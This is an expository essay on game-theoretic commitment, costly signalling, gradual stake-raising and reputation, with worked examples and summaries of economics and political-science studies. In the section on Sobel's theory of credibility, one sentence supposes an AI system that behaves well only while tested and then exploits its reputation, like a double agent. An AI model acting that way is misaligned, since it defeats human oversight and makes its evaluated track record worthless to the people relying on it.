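Caruana and Einav see a similar pattern in the competition between Boeing and Airbus to build a "superjumbo", a very large passenger aircraft. Both companies committed resources to developing one, but Boeing eventually backed out and Airbus launched the A380. Caruana and Einav cite a study by Benjamin Esty and Pankaj Ghemawat, who argued that the two firms were about equally able to commit themselves. However, Boeing already sold the 747, the closest substitute for a superjumbo, so it had more to lose from fierce competition among very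 large aircraft. An observer who looked only at early development spending would have missed this difference.

### First steps that the agent plans to abandon

An agent may intend to reverse a partial action even when reversing it is expensive. Suppose we change three payoffs in the entry example so that the entrant loses 4 in a price war and earns 5 in a peaceful market, and an incumbent that fights an absent rival earns 6 instead of 10.

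Suppose the incumbent now started out peacefully and the entrant came in at time 2. The incumbent could still drive the entrant out, but would end up with 6 − 2 = 4. It would rather share the market and earn 5, so its threat to fight later is no longer credible, and it has to start fighting at once.

At time 5, entering would cost the entrant as much as it could possibly earn, so it is committed to staying out whatever happens. The incumbent then stops fighting, pays the switching cost of 5, and ends up with 12 − 5 = 7, more than the 6 it would have earned by fighting until the deadline. Both firms foresee this from the beginning.

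The incumbent's preparations in this case are real and achieve their purpose, but they show only that it would fight if the entrant came in before time 5. It would be wrong to infer that the incumbent would finish what it started. The costly delay occurs even though neither side has private information, whereas economists often attribute such delays to one side's uncertainty about the other.

Caruana and Einav show, however, that when two players have two actions each, at most one of them changes course in equilibrium, and only once. A temporary choice that did not change what the other player did would only waste money. An observer of such a game should therefore not expect a long series of feints.

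### When it matters who moves next

The main result of Caruana and Einav's paper is that when two players have two actions each and can both revise their choices often enough, the outcome does not depend on the order or exact timing of moves. The same player stays out whether the incumbent or the entrant moves first. The players' relative power to commit comes from the payoffs and switching costs, not from the theorist's choice of who moves first.

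There are exceptions when the players are perfectly matched. In a fully symmetric battle of the sexes, both players would become committed at the same moment, so the result depends on who has the last chance to move before then. Any small difference between their payoffs removes this dependence.

The result also holds for two players with more than two actions, under some further conditions on costs. It does not hold in general for three or more players. Suppose a third firm is considering a move that both other firms would want to respond to, and it would benefit from the first firm's response but be hurt by the second's. It should make the move only if the first firm has the next turn. Allowing more frequent moves doesn't remove this dependence on turn order, because some firm still has to move next. Caruana and Einav found that some games with many players, including certain bargaining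 and entry games, avoid this problem.

The model also leaves out the lasting effects of many real first steps. A player's history has no effect on what happens next, because payoffs depend only on the final choices and each switching cost is sunk once paid. An entrant that started, stopped and started again would be in the same position as one that had started only once. Caruana and Einav note that a firm preparing to enter a market may acquire skills that it can't simply erase if it changes its mind. Those skills would make it easier to start again, so an observer would have some reason to keep watching the firm after it had stopped.

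### Doing part of the work early

An agent can also commit itself by completing part of the action while remaining free to do more. In 1987 Garth Saloner modelled this with two firms that can produce in two periods before they sell. As Caruana and Einav point out, players in his model can revise their actions in only one direction, because a firm can add to its early output but can't reduce it.

Suppose Alpha and Beta make battery cells in batches. Each batch costs $8,000 to make, and the price of a batch, in thousands of dollars, is 20 minus the total number of batches they sell. If both choose their output once, at the same time, each makes 4 batches and earns $16,000.

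Alpha wants Beta to make less, so it says it will make 6 batches. If Beta believed this, it would make only 3, and Alpha would earn $18,000. But if Beta is going to make 3, Alpha would rather make 4.5 and earn $20,250. Alpha's announcement is therefore not self-committing.

Now suppose Alpha makes the 6 batches in the first period and Beta makes none. Alpha's production costs are then sunk, which changes its incentives. If Beta then makes 3 batches, Alpha can sell all 6 of its own for 6 × $11,000 = $66,000. Scrapping 1.5 of them would raise the price to $12,500 but cut Alpha's revenue to $56,250. Alpha will therefore sell everything it has made, so Beta does best by making only 3.

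The amount that Alpha makes early determines how much effect it has. The table assumes that Beta waits until the second period.

| Alpha's early output | Alpha's final output | Beta's output | Alpha's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 batches | 4 | 4 | $16,000 |
| 5 batches | 5 | 3.5 | $17,500 |
| 6 batches | 6 | 3 | $18,000 |
| 7 batches | 7 | 2.5 | $17,500 |

A partial action changes what an agent will do later only if it goes beyond what the agent would otherwise have chosen. Alpha's first 4 batches make no difference, even though Beta can see them and Alpha can't unmake them, because Alpha would have produced that many anyway. If Alpha goes too far, as with the seventh batch, Beta still cuts back, but Alpha loses money.

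But Beta may also make 4 batches in the first period, and it can't unmake them either. Alpha would then earn only $12,000 by making 6, so it does better to make 4 as well. The chance to start early therefore doesn't determine who will use it, since there is one equilibrium in which Alpha leads, one in which Beta leads, and one in which both make 4 batches early and neither gains an advantage.

A firm that starts producing early while it is unsure about future demand also gives up the chance to learn more about it before producing. This may deter even a firm that would gain a lot from committing itself.

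### Small steps towards a joint project

In the examples so far, agents have used first steps to push a rival out, but each partner in a joint project hopes that its own contribution will bring the other in.

Suppose two firms need an access road that costs $12 million and is worth $8 million to each. Neither would build it alone. If one firm promises to pay half, the other may doubt that the money will arrive. But if the first firm builds half the road, only $6 million of work remains, and the second firm gains $2 million by finishing it.

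This works if the second firm must decide now. But the first firm also values the finished road at $8 million, so it too would gain by paying the remaining $6 million. If either firm can finish the road later, each would like to wait for the other to pay. By making the road cheaper to finish, the first firm has also made its own further work more credible, which gives the second firm a reason to do nothing.

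Other joint projects bring benefits before they are finished, and for these, small steps can achieve what a single large step can't. Suppose two farms want to raise the flood bank along a river. Every dollar that either farm spends, up to a total of $100,000, is worth 75 cents to each of them. A farm that spends a dollar therefore loses 25 cents, but the two farms together gain 50 cents.

If the first farm spends $50,000 and trusts the second to do the same, the second should take the benefit and spend nothing, because paying its share would leave it $12,500 worse off. The first farm can foresee this, so it won't start.

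Now suppose the farms take turns and each step is half as large as the one before. The first farm spends $50,000, the second spends $25,000, the first spends $12,500, and so on. If either misses a step, the other stops for good. The second farm's first payment, taken alone, would lose it $6,250. But paying will bring a further $12,500 of work from the first farm, which is worth $9,375 to the second. The same comparison holds at every later step, so neither farm ever wants to stop. Total spending approaches $100,000, and both farms come out ahead, although the one that went first gains much less.

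Nobody can take back work on a flood bank, so each step leaves less for the farms to gain from each other. The steps therefore have to shrink, but not too fast. In this example, each has to be at least a third as large as the one before, or the farm whose turn it is will prefer to stop. There must also be no step that both farms know will be the last. The farm due to make it would lose money and get nothing in return, so it would stop, and its partner would then have no reason to make the step before it.

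Going slowly also reduces the farms' joint gain. Suppose each step takes a season, and a dollar's worth of benefits next season is worth 90 cents today. Each step must now be at least 37% as large as the previous one. The farms do best by completing about 63% of the work in the first step, and even then they lose about 6% of the joint gain through delay.

If each dollar of spending is worth only 55 cents to each farm, both are more tempted to stop. Each step must then be at least 91% as large as the one before, so the first step can cover at most 9% of the work. The farms now lose half of their joint gain through delay. If they also valued next season's benefits at less than about 82 cents on the dollar, the steps would have to grow over time for both farms to keep spending. This is impossible on a project of limited size, so they could never begin.

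Anat Admati and Motty Perry published an early model of joint projects in 1991. As in Saloner's model, players can revise their actions in only one direction. Kurzban, McCabe and colleagues (2001), in *Incremental Commitment and Reciprocity in a Real-Time Public Goods Game*, studied small commitments in the laboratory. Their subjects could contribute to a public good, which benefits every member of a group whether or not that member has paid for it. They tested the idea that people are willing to contribute if they believe others are contributing similar amounts, and that small commitments protect them from giving much more than everyone else. The first of their two experiments supported this idea, which fits the example of the farms, where neither farm is ever more than one step ahead of what its partner has agreed to do.

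### Words that become binding by degrees

Talk can work similarly if speakers gradually lose the ability to take back what they said. This should be most useful when people agree on the best result but fear that someone will let the others down.

The minimum-effort game, in which the lowest effort in a group sets everyone's return, is a standard test of this. In Vecon Lab's *Minimum Effort Coordination Experiment*, a program for running the game, any common level of effort is a Nash equilibrium as long as a unit of effort costs each person less than they gain from a one-unit rise in the group's minimum.

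Suppose each person chooses an effort from 1 to 7, receives $2 for each unit of the lowest effort anyone chooses, and pays $1 for each unit of their own effort. Each person earns $7 if everyone chooses 7 and $1 if everyone chooses 1. Someone who chooses 7 when the lowest effort is 1 loses $5.

If the only plausible choices are 7 and 1, choosing 7 is worthwhile when the chance that everyone else will choose it is above 50%. With one partner, that partner only has to be slightly more likely than not to choose 7. If people decide independently, each of the others must be about 87% likely to choose 7 in a group of six, and about 93% likely in a group of ten. A promise that would be reassuring between two people may therefore be too weak in a large group, even though nobody has a reason to lie.

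Suppose the members lock in their efforts one at a time, where everyone can see. The last member does best by matching the lowest effort so far. The member before her knows this and should do the same, and so on back to the first member, who can safely choose 7. If everyone understands this, the only possible result is that they all choose 7. The argument fails if the members can't see what others have locked in, or if they all lock in at the same moment, because they are then back in the original game.

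Caruana and Einav obtain a similar result from switching costs. In their model with two players and two actions, players who agree on the best outcome always reach it. In the stag hunt, for example, both hunt stag.

Locking in a high effort all at once still takes some courage, since the first member to do so loses $5 if anyone later makes a mistake. The risk is smaller if the commitment starts weak and grows stronger. For example, people might be able to revise their choices only at random moments before a deadline. If these moments come at a constant rate, averaging one a minute, a choice made with three minutes left has about a 5% chance of being final, while one made with 30 seconds left has a 61% chance. People can therefore try a high effort early, see whether others follow, and probably still retreat if they don't.

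Kamada and Kandori (2020), in *Revision Games*, analyse games in which players watch each other's prepared actions and get random chances to revise them. They show that players can sometimes cooperate, and they apply the theory to electoral campaigns and to the period before a stock exchange opens. Players face no penalty for revising, but a prepared action is still partly binding because the player may not get another chance to change it.

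Avoyan and Ramos (2023), in *A Road to Efficiency through Communication and Commitment*, tested gradual commitment in the minimum-effort game. Before the game, subjects could communicate while incrementally committing to what they said. In theory, this makes the efficient outcome the only result, as in the example where members lock in their efforts one at a time. Gradual commitment significantly increased subjects' payoffs and produced higher efficiency than several forms of nonbinding communication.

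Gradual commitment worked better than non-binding talk, so the subjects probably needed more than a chance to discuss their plans. The result suggests that people trust a statement more as it becomes harder to withdraw, at least when they all want the same outcome. It doesn't show that gradual commitment would help in a game of chicken, where each player wants to be the first to commit to standing firm.

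Binding may not be the only way to solve the problem. In another experiment, *Perfect and imperfect real-time monitoring in a minimum-effort game* (Deck and Nikiforakis, 2012) found that almost all groups reached the best equilibrium when every member could watch everyone else's choices in real time.

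## How a first step separates sincere agents from bluffers

The incumbent can learn something from a foundation even if laying it doesn't change what the entrant wants to do next. If the foundation is a small part of the plant's cost, a bluffer that laid one would still lose money by finishing the plant. The strength of the foundation as evidence of sincerity then depends on how much it costs sincere firms and bluffers, and on how much each would gain by convincing the incumbent.

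### When only sincere firms take the step

Suppose either type of firm gains $6 million if it convinces the incumbent to hold back. A sincere firm needs a foundation anyway, so laying one earlier than it would like costs it only an extra $2 million. A bluffer has no use for a foundation and loses $8 million on it. If the incumbent holds back only when it sees a foundation, a sincere firm gains a net $4 million by laying one, while a bluffer would lose a net $2 million. Only sincere firms then lay foundations, so the incumbent can tell the two types apart with certainty.

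The types separate in this way when

c(sincere) < B < c(bluffer),

where B is the gain from convincing the observer and c is what the step costs each type.

Spence (1973) derived a condition like this for education in *Job Market Signaling*. In his example, some workers produce 1 for their employer and others produce 2, but employers can't tell them apart. A unit of education costs the less productive workers 1 and the more productive workers 1/2, and doesn't make either group more productive. Employers pay 2 to anyone with at least y* units of education and 1 to everyone else. Since meeting the requirement raises a worker's pay by 1, the less productive workers get no education if y* is above 1, and the more productive workers get y* units if y*/2 is below 1. Any requirement between 1 and 2 units therefore separates the two groups.

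Raising the requirement from 1.1 units to 1.9 costs the productive workers more but gives employers no new information. Likewise, once a foundation costs a bluffer more than $6 million, the incumbent learns nothing extra from a more expensive one.

Suppose a warehouse company will buy the site, so a bluffer can recover half of the $8 million. The foundation then costs the bluffer $4 million, and it would come out $2 million ahead by laying one. If both types lay foundations, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the incumbent's estimate does not change. The foundation still costs a bluffer twice as much as it costs a sincere firm, but this difference no longer helps the incumbent tell them apart, because the gain from convincing the incumbent exceeds both costs.

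Firms may keep laying foundations even though the incumbent learns nothing from them, because a firm without one would look like a bluffer. Spence found the same problem in his model of the job market. If half the workers are of each type, employers might pay 1.5 to anyone with 0.4 units of education and 1 to anyone with less. Every worker then gets the 0.4 units, and employers can't tell the two types apart.

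This outcome requires that the incumbent would hold back at its original estimate. Suppose instead that it starts with a 50% estimate that the builder is sincere and holds back only at 60% or more. If all bluffers laid foundations, the estimate would stay at 50%, the incumbent would expand anyway, and the bluffers would have wasted their money. If no bluffers did, a foundation would be completely convincing, so every bluffer would want one. In equilibrium, two-thirds of bluffers lay a foundation, so seeing one raises the incumbent's estimate to exactly 60%. The foundation is therefore only weak evidence of sincerity, with a likelihood ratio of 1.5.

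The two types can also separate when the step costs them the same, as long as they gain different amounts from it. A sincere firm that expects to sell cells for decades may value the incumbent's restraint at $6 million, while a bluffer that only imports a few cells may value it at $3 million. A step that costs $5 million would then be worth taking only for the sincere firm.

### Sinking costs and tying hands

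*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) distinguishes two ways a leader can make a threat more credible. He can sink costs, which means spending money at the start, for example to mobilise troops. Or he can tie his hands, which means arranging to face a penalty only if he doesn't follow through, such as the anger of voters at home. In the plant example, the firm sinks costs when it pays for advertising, and ties its hands when it accepts a grant that it must repay if it doesn't build.

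Suppose a leader threatens war unless a rival withdraws from some territory. He is bluffing, and a withdrawal is worth 6 to him. He would lose by sinking a cost of 8, even if the rival were certain to withdraw. If he instead makes a public vow that carries a penalty of 10 for breaking it, he loses nothing if the rival withdraws, so the bluff is worthwhile when the chance of withdrawal is above 62.5%. The more readily rivals believe such vows, the more tempting it is to make a false one. But a sincere leader would rather tie his hands with a vow than sink costs, because he intends to follow through and so expects no penalty.

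Many first steps both sink costs and tie hands. Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, points out that a state must pay for mobilising its troops whatever happens, but mobilising also makes it more likely to win a war and so more willing to fight one. In models where a signal does only one of these things, leaders never bluff in equilibrium. Slantchev shows that they can sometimes bluff when a signal does both.

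*Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek 2020) adds two other kinds of cost. "Installment costs" are costs the agent will pay later whatever it does, such as the cost of running a military base abroad. "Reducible costs" are costs it has already paid but can offset by following through. For example, a state that buys weapons it would need in a war has paid part of the cost of fighting in advance. A sincere firm's foundation is similar, since the firm would have to pay for one eventually.

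Quek finds an example in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. Just before the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev wrote to propose a peaceful settlement, his military intelligence service reported that American hospitals had orders to prepare for casualties. Preparing hospitals would do little to win a war, but it would reduce the losses from fighting one. Khrushchev had also just learned that American forces were on high alert and that an American journalist had told Soviet agents an intervention in Cuba was imminent, so it is hard to say how much the hospital report influenced him.

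Quek compared the four kinds of cost in survey experiments with 1,707 American adults. Everyone read that Country X had threatened war unless Country Z withdrew from a disputed territory. Each person saw one kind of cost, set at 0, 2 or 10 on a scale from "costless" to "extremely costly", and rated how likely X was to carry out its threat, from 0 to 6.

| Kind of cost | What people read about X | Was a cost of 2 more credible than 0? | Was a cost of 10 more credible than 0? |
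|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | Has paid the cost and cannot recover it | No | Yes |
| Tied hands | Will pay the cost only if it does not carry out the threat | No | Yes |
| Installment | Will pay the cost over time, whatever it does | No | Yes |
| Reducible | Has paid the cost and gets it back if it carries out the threat | Yes | Yes |

The difference between reducible costs and tied hands is striking because X's final payoffs are the same in both. With a cost of 2, X ends up with 0 if it carries out the threat and −2 if it doesn't. The two cases differ only in whether X has already paid. This suggests that people may find a modest payment already made more convincing than an equal penalty the agent has yet to face, which would favour partial actions over stated commitments. But some participants may have read "gets back a value of 2" as a reward for going to war. They were also judging imaginary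 countries and had nothing to lose by being wrong.

Observers can miss good evidence as well as trust bad evidence. In an earlier experiment, Quek had subjects play a game in which some could sink costs to support a threat. Subjects randomly assigned high resolve were more likely to sink costs, which made the signal informative. But receivers were just as likely to give way without it. The cost was 2 out of 10, which receivers may have thought too small to matter.

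### Several steps in a row

An agent usually takes many steps before it finishes anything, and an observer can update after each one. Suppose sincere agents always continue, while bluffers continue at each step with probability 0.7. Each step then has a likelihood ratio of 1/0.7, or about 1.43. If an observer starts with 100 sincere agents and 100 bluffers, about 34 bluffers remain after three steps, so an agent that is still going has about a 74% chance of being sincere. That chance passes 95% after nine steps.

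The calculation assumes that 30% of the remaining bluffers drop out at every step. If instead 30 of the 100 bluffers give up at once and the other 70 are prepared to go on for a long time, the first step would still raise the probability of sincerity from 50% to 59%, but the next two would not change it. An observer who applied the same ratio at all three steps would be too confident that the agent was sincere.

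So the number of steps an agent has taken is a poor measure of the evidence that it is sincere. The observer needs to know what a bluffer who has already taken the previous steps would lose by taking each further one, and what the bluffer could still gain by continuing.

### Bluffers who save their betrayal for later

A patient bluffer may gain a lot by continuing. Consider a double agent who sends reports to a foreign government that thinks he works for it. Each true report loses his real employers 2 points, but a single lie at a critical moment would gain them 50 if believed. He can send 24 true reports, losing 48 points in total, and still come out ahead. In general, a bluffer who expects to gain V from a late betrayal will imitate any series of steps that loses less than V in total, if he has no better time to strike.

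A loyal agent and a double agent would both have sent the 24 true reports, so the reports have a likelihood ratio of 1 and are not evidence of loyalty. If the foreign government wrongly assumed that a double agent tells the truth only 70% of the time, its estimate of the probability that he was loyal would have risen from 50% to 99.98% just before the lie.

Sobel (1985), in *A Theory of Credibility*, modelled relationships in which one side is unsure of the other's motives and can learn about them only from the other's actions. An agent becomes credible by repeatedly giving accurate and valuable information or doing useful services. Sobel also identified when the agent benefits from exploiting its reputation. An AI system that behaved well only while people were testing it would be following a similar strategy.

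A good record is therefore weakest as evidence when the next decision matters much more than all the earlier ones. The foreign government should still use the agent's reports on small matters, because he has every reason to keep them accurate, but it should be most careful when it would stake the most on his report.

### Raising the stakes slowly

An observer who controls the stakes can try to get a bluffer to betray them early. For example, a wholesaler might supply a new shop on credit. For every $100 of credit, the owner can either pay the bill and make a $10 profit or disappear with $100 worth of goods. He values a dollar received next month at 80 cents today.

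If the wholesaler doubles the credit limit each month, a dishonest owner waits. Paying this month earns him $10 and lets him disappear next month with $200, which is worth $160 today. If the limit stays the same, waiting is worth only $10 + $80 = $90, so he takes the $100 now. He is indifferent when the limit rises by 12.5% a month. If it rises more slowly, he does best to disappear at once, while the limit is still small.

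An honest owner, who would lose other business by cheating, might gain only $40 from disappearing with $100 of goods. Even if the limit never rises, paying every bill is worth at least $50 to him, so he keeps paying. If the wholesaler starts the limit at $1,000 and raises it by 12% a month, the limit reaches $10,000 after 21 months, and the wholesaler loses only $1,000 to a dishonest owner.

Hua and Watson (2022), in *Starting small in project choice*, use the same comparison in a more general model, where agents differ in how much they would gain by betraying their partner. In one example, 38% of agents are good types, who can cooperate forever, and Hua and Watson describe two equilibria. In the first, every bad type betrays in the first period, so after one cooperative act the observer is certain that the agent is good. In the second, every bad type waits to betray until the stakes reach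 their maximum in period 30, so after 29 periods of cooperation the probability that the agent is good is still 38%.

The wholesaler may find it hard to keep to its own schedule, though. If every dishonest owner disappears in the first month, the wholesaler knows the remaining owners are honest and will want to offer them full credit immediately. But a dishonest owner who expects this will pay the first bill and wait for the larger limit. Raising the stakes slowly therefore exposes bluffers early only if the observer can resist speeding up once things are going well.

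Watson (1999), in *Starting small and renegotiation*, found that partners who jointly set the stakes start small even when they can reconsider those stakes as they learn about each other. In a companion paper, *Starting Small and Commitment*, he found that the types separate quickly in the best equilibria without this renegotiation requirement. Good types can then cooperate however pessimistic they are about each other at first, though they may have to start with very little at stake.

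### Stakes that are too small

A first step with almost nothing at stake is hardly more credible than cheap talk. The political scientist Andrew Kydd modeled how states that distrust each other can avoid this problem. Yoder and Haynes (2020) later tested his model in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*. In the model, two states play two rounds, and in each round both choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each state is either benign or hostile, and only it knows which.

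| What happens | Payoff to a benign state | Payoff to a hostile state |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 2 | 1 |
| It defects and the other cooperates | 1 | 2 |
| Both defect | 0 | 0 |
| It cooperates and the other defects | −1 | −1 |

First-round payoffs are these numbers multiplied by α, the importance of the first round relative to the second. Let t be the probability that the other state is benign. Suppose hostile states defect in the first round, while benign states cooperate in the first round and cooperate again in the second only if the other side cooperated in the first.

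A hostile state expects 2αt by defecting at once. If it pretends to be benign, it expects α(2t − 1) in the first round, then 2t from exploiting a benign partner in the second. It therefore shows its true type at once if α is greater than 2t. A benign state expects α(3t − 1) + 2t by cooperating and αt by defecting, so it cooperates if α(1 − 2t) is less than 2t. When t is below one half, the two types separate if

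2t < α < 2t / (1 − 2t).

If each state thinks there is a one-in-three chance that the other is benign, α must be between 2/3 and 2. With smaller stakes, a hostile state would rather hide its type until the second round. With larger stakes, a benign state is too afraid of exploitation to cooperate. Kydd argues that some suitable level of stakes exists however little the two sides trust each other, and the formula supports this claim. But the range becomes very narrow when trust is low. If the chance is only one in ten, α must be between 0.2 and 0.25, so the two sides would need to judge the stakes very accurately.

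Yoder and Haynes tested the model with 321 subjects, nearly all undergraduates, who played for money with randomly assigned types. Cooperation in the first round was much better evidence that a player was benign when more was at stake. Benign players sent less than 60% of the cooperative signals at the lowest stakes and nearly 85% at the highest. If about half of all players were benign, these shares correspond to likelihood ratios of less than 1.5 and about 5.5. Observers' reported trust also rose more after cooperation at higher stakes, so they understood this at least roughly.

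But benign players were also less willing to cooperate when the stakes were high. Pairs of benign players therefore cooperated most often in the second round after intermediate first-round stakes, as Kydd's model predicts. They still cooperated much less than the model predicts. When players started with a one-in-three chance of facing a benign partner, 60% to 80% of benign pairs failed to cooperate in the second round, even with intermediate stakes. Fully rational players should have overcome this distrust at some of those intermediate stakes.

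In *Starting Small*, Andreoni, Kuhn and Samuelson (2016) had subjects play a prisoner's dilemma twice with the same partner and choose how to divide a fixed total stake between the two rounds. In an earlier experiment, where a computer set the stakes at random, pairs earned most when about a third of the total was at stake in the first round. Subjects who could choose moved towards this split over time, and they earned more from it than pairs who had been assigned it by the computer.

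This could be because the choice of stakes is a signal. A player who proposes a sensible split shows that she understands the game and may plan to cooperate. But the computer picked one of the two partners' proposals and didn't show players whose it was, so they couldn't be sure that the split came from their partner.

### How quickly a reputation forms

A bluffer who faces a long series of observers may do best by behaving like a sincere type nearly all the time, and some bluffers never find it worthwhile to betray anyone. Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, showed that this can happen even if observers have only a little doubt about the agent's payoffs. If they have no doubt, an agent in a game of known length often has no reason to build a reputation. A reputation is worthless to it in the last round, so it has no reason to protect one in the round before,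 and so on back to the first. The same would be true of the two farms if they knew which step on the flood bank was the last.

In 1989 Drew Fudenberg and David Levine calculated how long observers could go on doubting an agent that always behaves in the same way. They assumed that observers give some probability p, however small, to a "committed type" that always takes a particular action. Call it a surprise when an observer thinks the action has a probability below some threshold q, and then sees the agent take it. The committed type was certain to take the action, so by Bayes' rule each surprise multiplies the probability of that type by more than 1/q. This probability can never exceed 1, so the number of surprises can be at most

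ln(p) / ln(q).

With a prior of 1% and a threshold of one half, the formula gives about 6.6, so there can be at most six surprises. Each one at least doubles the probability of the committed type, and six doublings would take it from 1% to 64%. After that, observers must think the action more likely than not. Even with a prior of one in a million, the maximum is 19.

The bound limits the number of surprises, but not when they happen, and it applies only while the agent keeps taking the action. Observers may also correctly predict the agent's next action without knowing its type. After the double agent's first few true reports, the foreign government would correctly expect most of the later ones to be true, but this would not protect it from the lie.

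Observers may also be unable to see exactly what the agent did, and a false reputation can then fade. For example, a restaurant's customers can taste the food but can't see how hard the chef works. A careful chef serves a bad meal 10% of the time, and a careless one 40% of the time. If customers are 99% sure that the chef is a committed type who always takes care, one bad meal lowers their estimate only to about 96%. A chef who isn't committed can therefore be careless now and then without losing much of this reputation. But the extra bad meals add up over the years, and customers eventually work out that the chef isn't committed. In 2004 Martin Cripps, George Mailath and Larry Samuelson proved that, under fairly general conditions, an agent can't permanently keep a false reputation for behaviour that it wouldn't choose if everyone knew its type, though it may benefit from that reputation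 for a long time.

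## How a first step reveals a plan when preferences are known

In a game with several equilibria, such as the one between two firms in a market with room for one plant, knowing what an agent wants isn't enough to predict what it will do. An early move can show which equilibrium the agent expects, and so what it plans to do next. Game theorists call this inference forward induction. The observer assumes the agent's earlier choice was rational and works out which plan would have made it so.

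### Turning down a sure thing

Suppose a friend offers Ann an evening's work that is worth 2 to her. If she turns it down, she and Ben will go out, and each must choose between a concert and a football match without knowing the other's choice. Ben sees whether she turns the work down. The table lists Ann's payoff first.

| | Ben goes to the concert | Ben goes to the match |
|---|---|---|
| Ann goes to the concert | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |
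| Ann goes to the match | 0, 0 | 1, 3 |

Without the offer of work, this is a battle of the sexes with three equilibria. They both go to the concert, they both go to the match, or each picks their own favourite with probability 3/4. Ann expects 3, 1 and 0.75 respectively. With the offer, Ben can reason as follows:

1. Ann knows the payoffs and wants to get as much as she can.
2. If she turned down the work and went to the match, she would get at most 1, which is less than 2.
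3. So if she turns down the work, she must be planning to go to the concert.
4. Ben gets 1 by joining her there and nothing by going to the match, so he should go to the concert.

If Ann expects Ben to work this out, she turns down the work and gets 3.

Turning down the work matters only because it would have been foolish under any other plan. It doesn't change Ann's incentives for the rest of the evening, because she has given up the 2 wherever she goes. Ben also learns nothing about her preferences from it, since he already knows them.

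Elon Kohlberg and Jean-François Mertens used a game like this in 1986 to show a weakness of backward induction, which solves the last stage of a game first and ignores how the players got there. Both going to the match is an equilibrium of the last stage, so backward induction allows Ann to expect only 1 from going out and to take the work instead. But this requires Ben to go to the match even after he sees her give up 2. In 1989 Eric van Damme proposed that in any such game, if exactly one equilibrium would give the player more than the option she turned down, the players should expect that one.

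What Ben can learn therefore depends on how much the work is worth. If it were worth only 0.5, Ann might turn it down whatever she planned to do, and Ben would learn nothing. If it were worth more than 3, she would always take it. Between 1 and 3, turning it down suggests that she plans to go to the concert, but she also has to be confident that Ben will understand. Giving up work worth x makes sense only if she thinks the chance that he will go to the concert is at least x/3. She needs to be 67% sure when the work is worth 2, and 97% sure when it is worth 2.9.

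The same reasoning applies to the two firms. A firm that builds alone earns $100 million, but if both build, each loses $50 million. Suppose one firm refuses a $40 million offer for its site. Selling would have been better than leaving the site empty, so its rival should expect it to build. Refusing makes sense only if the firm thinks the chance that its rival will also build is below 40%.

### Money that nobody burns

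Ann may be able to get her way without giving up anything. In *Signaling Future Actions and the Potential for Sacrifice*, Ben-Porath and Dekel (1992) study games in which one player can first burn money, that is, throw away some of her own payoff while the other watches. Van Damme had independently described a similar example. In Ben-Porath and Dekel's version, there is no offer of work, each player's favourite outcome is worth 5 instead of 3, and Ann can burn 2 before they choose where to go.

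1. If Ann burned 2 and went to the match, she would end up with −1 at best. She can't get less than 0 if she burns nothing, so she won't do this.
2. If Ben sees her burn 2, he should therefore expect her at the concert and go there himself.
3. Ann can thus count on getting 5 − 2 = 3 by burning.
4. If she burned nothing and went to the match, she would get at most 1, so she won't do this either.
5. If Ben sees her burn nothing, he should again expect her at the concert.

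They both go to the concert, and Ann gets 5 and keeps her money. Ben sees nothing happen, but he can infer Ann's plan from what she could have done instead.

Ben-Porath and Dekel prove a general version of this result. It applies whenever the player who can burn money prefers one outcome to every other and the other player would lose by departing from it. She must also be able to burn money in small enough amounts. One of their examples shows why. Suppose Ann and Ben each get 90 at the concert, 72 at the match and nothing if they go to different places. By randomising, Ann can average 40 whatever Ben does.

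If she can burn only 33, Ben could infer from her doing so that she plans to go to the concert, since the match would then leave her with at most 39. But burning 33 and going to the concert would leave her with only 57, and she might get 72 by burning nothing and going to the match. Ben therefore learns nothing if she doesn't burn. Now suppose she can also burn 16. If she did this and went to the match, she would get at most 56, less than the 57 she could have had by burning 33. Ben could therefore also infer from her burning 16 that she plans to go to the concert, where she would get 74. This is more than the 72 she could get by burning nothing and going to the match, so Ben can now rule out the match even if she burns nothing.

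To reach this conclusion, Ben has to work out what he would have thought if Ann had burned 33, what that would have implied if she had burned 16, and what both imply when she does neither. He also has to believe that Ann has gone through the same steps.

### When the observer can respond

Ben may be able to burn money too. Suppose Ann again has an offer of work worth 2, the favourite outcomes are still worth 5, and Ben can burn 2 after he sees her turn the work down. If he burned the money and went to the concert, he would end up with −1, so burning it shows that he is going to the match. Ann then does best to join him and get 1 instead of 0. Ben ends up with 3, more than the 1 he would get by yielding. Ann can foresee this, so she takes the work.

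Ben-Porath and Dekel show that if players take turns burning money before an ordinary battle of the sexes, the last one to burn has the advantage. If they burn money at the same time, they can fail to cooperate even when both want the same outcome. This happens if each expects the other to cooperate only when she alone burns money, so both burn it.

Costly signals of type don't have this weakness. If a foundation proves that the entrant has low costs, the incumbent can't raise those costs by spending its own money. A plan is easier to undermine because the agent can still change it. Ben-Porath and Dekel therefore consider the signalling of future actions problematic in practice. Their objection applies especially to large projects like the plant, since a rival usually has months or years to respond.

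### Mistakes and surprises

Ben might also think Ann turned down the work by mistake. In the original game, where the favourite outcomes are worth 3, he should go to the concert only if he is at least 75% sure that she will be there. Suppose that out of 100 people in Ann's position, 10 turn down the work to go to the concert, and 4 turn it down carelessly and then pick an event at random. Of these 14 people, 12 go to the concert, so Ben should go there too. But if 12 rather than 4 are careless, only 16 of the 22 go to the concert, or about 73%, and Ben should go to the match.

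This doubt can be self-fulfilling. If Ann expects Ben to treat her refusal as a mistake, she takes the work. Most people who refuse it are then careless, so Ben is right to treat refusals as mistakes.

In 2002 Pierpaolo Battigalli and Marciano Siniscalchi set out what players must believe for forward induction to work. They defined "strong belief" as a belief that a player keeps until he sees something that contradicts it. Ben must strongly believe that Ann is rational. Even if he was certain that she would take the work, he must give up that prediction when she turns it down and keep his belief in her rationality. Ann must also expect him to do so. Longer arguments, such as the one about burning money, need more layers of the players' strong beliefs about each other's strong beliefs.

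People may revise their beliefs differently. *Level-k Thinking in the Extensive Form* (Schipper and Zhou, 2024) analyses players who reason a limited number of steps. The simplest such player expects the other to choose at random. In Ann's place, she would expect 1.5 from the concert and take the work. If Ben thinks Ann reasons like this, he can't explain why she turned the work down, so he may assume that she will now choose at random. He then expects 1.5 from the match and 0.5 from the concert, so he goes to the match. If he had used forward induction, he would have gone to the concert, given the same payoffs and the same first step from Ann.

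### Experiments with an outside option

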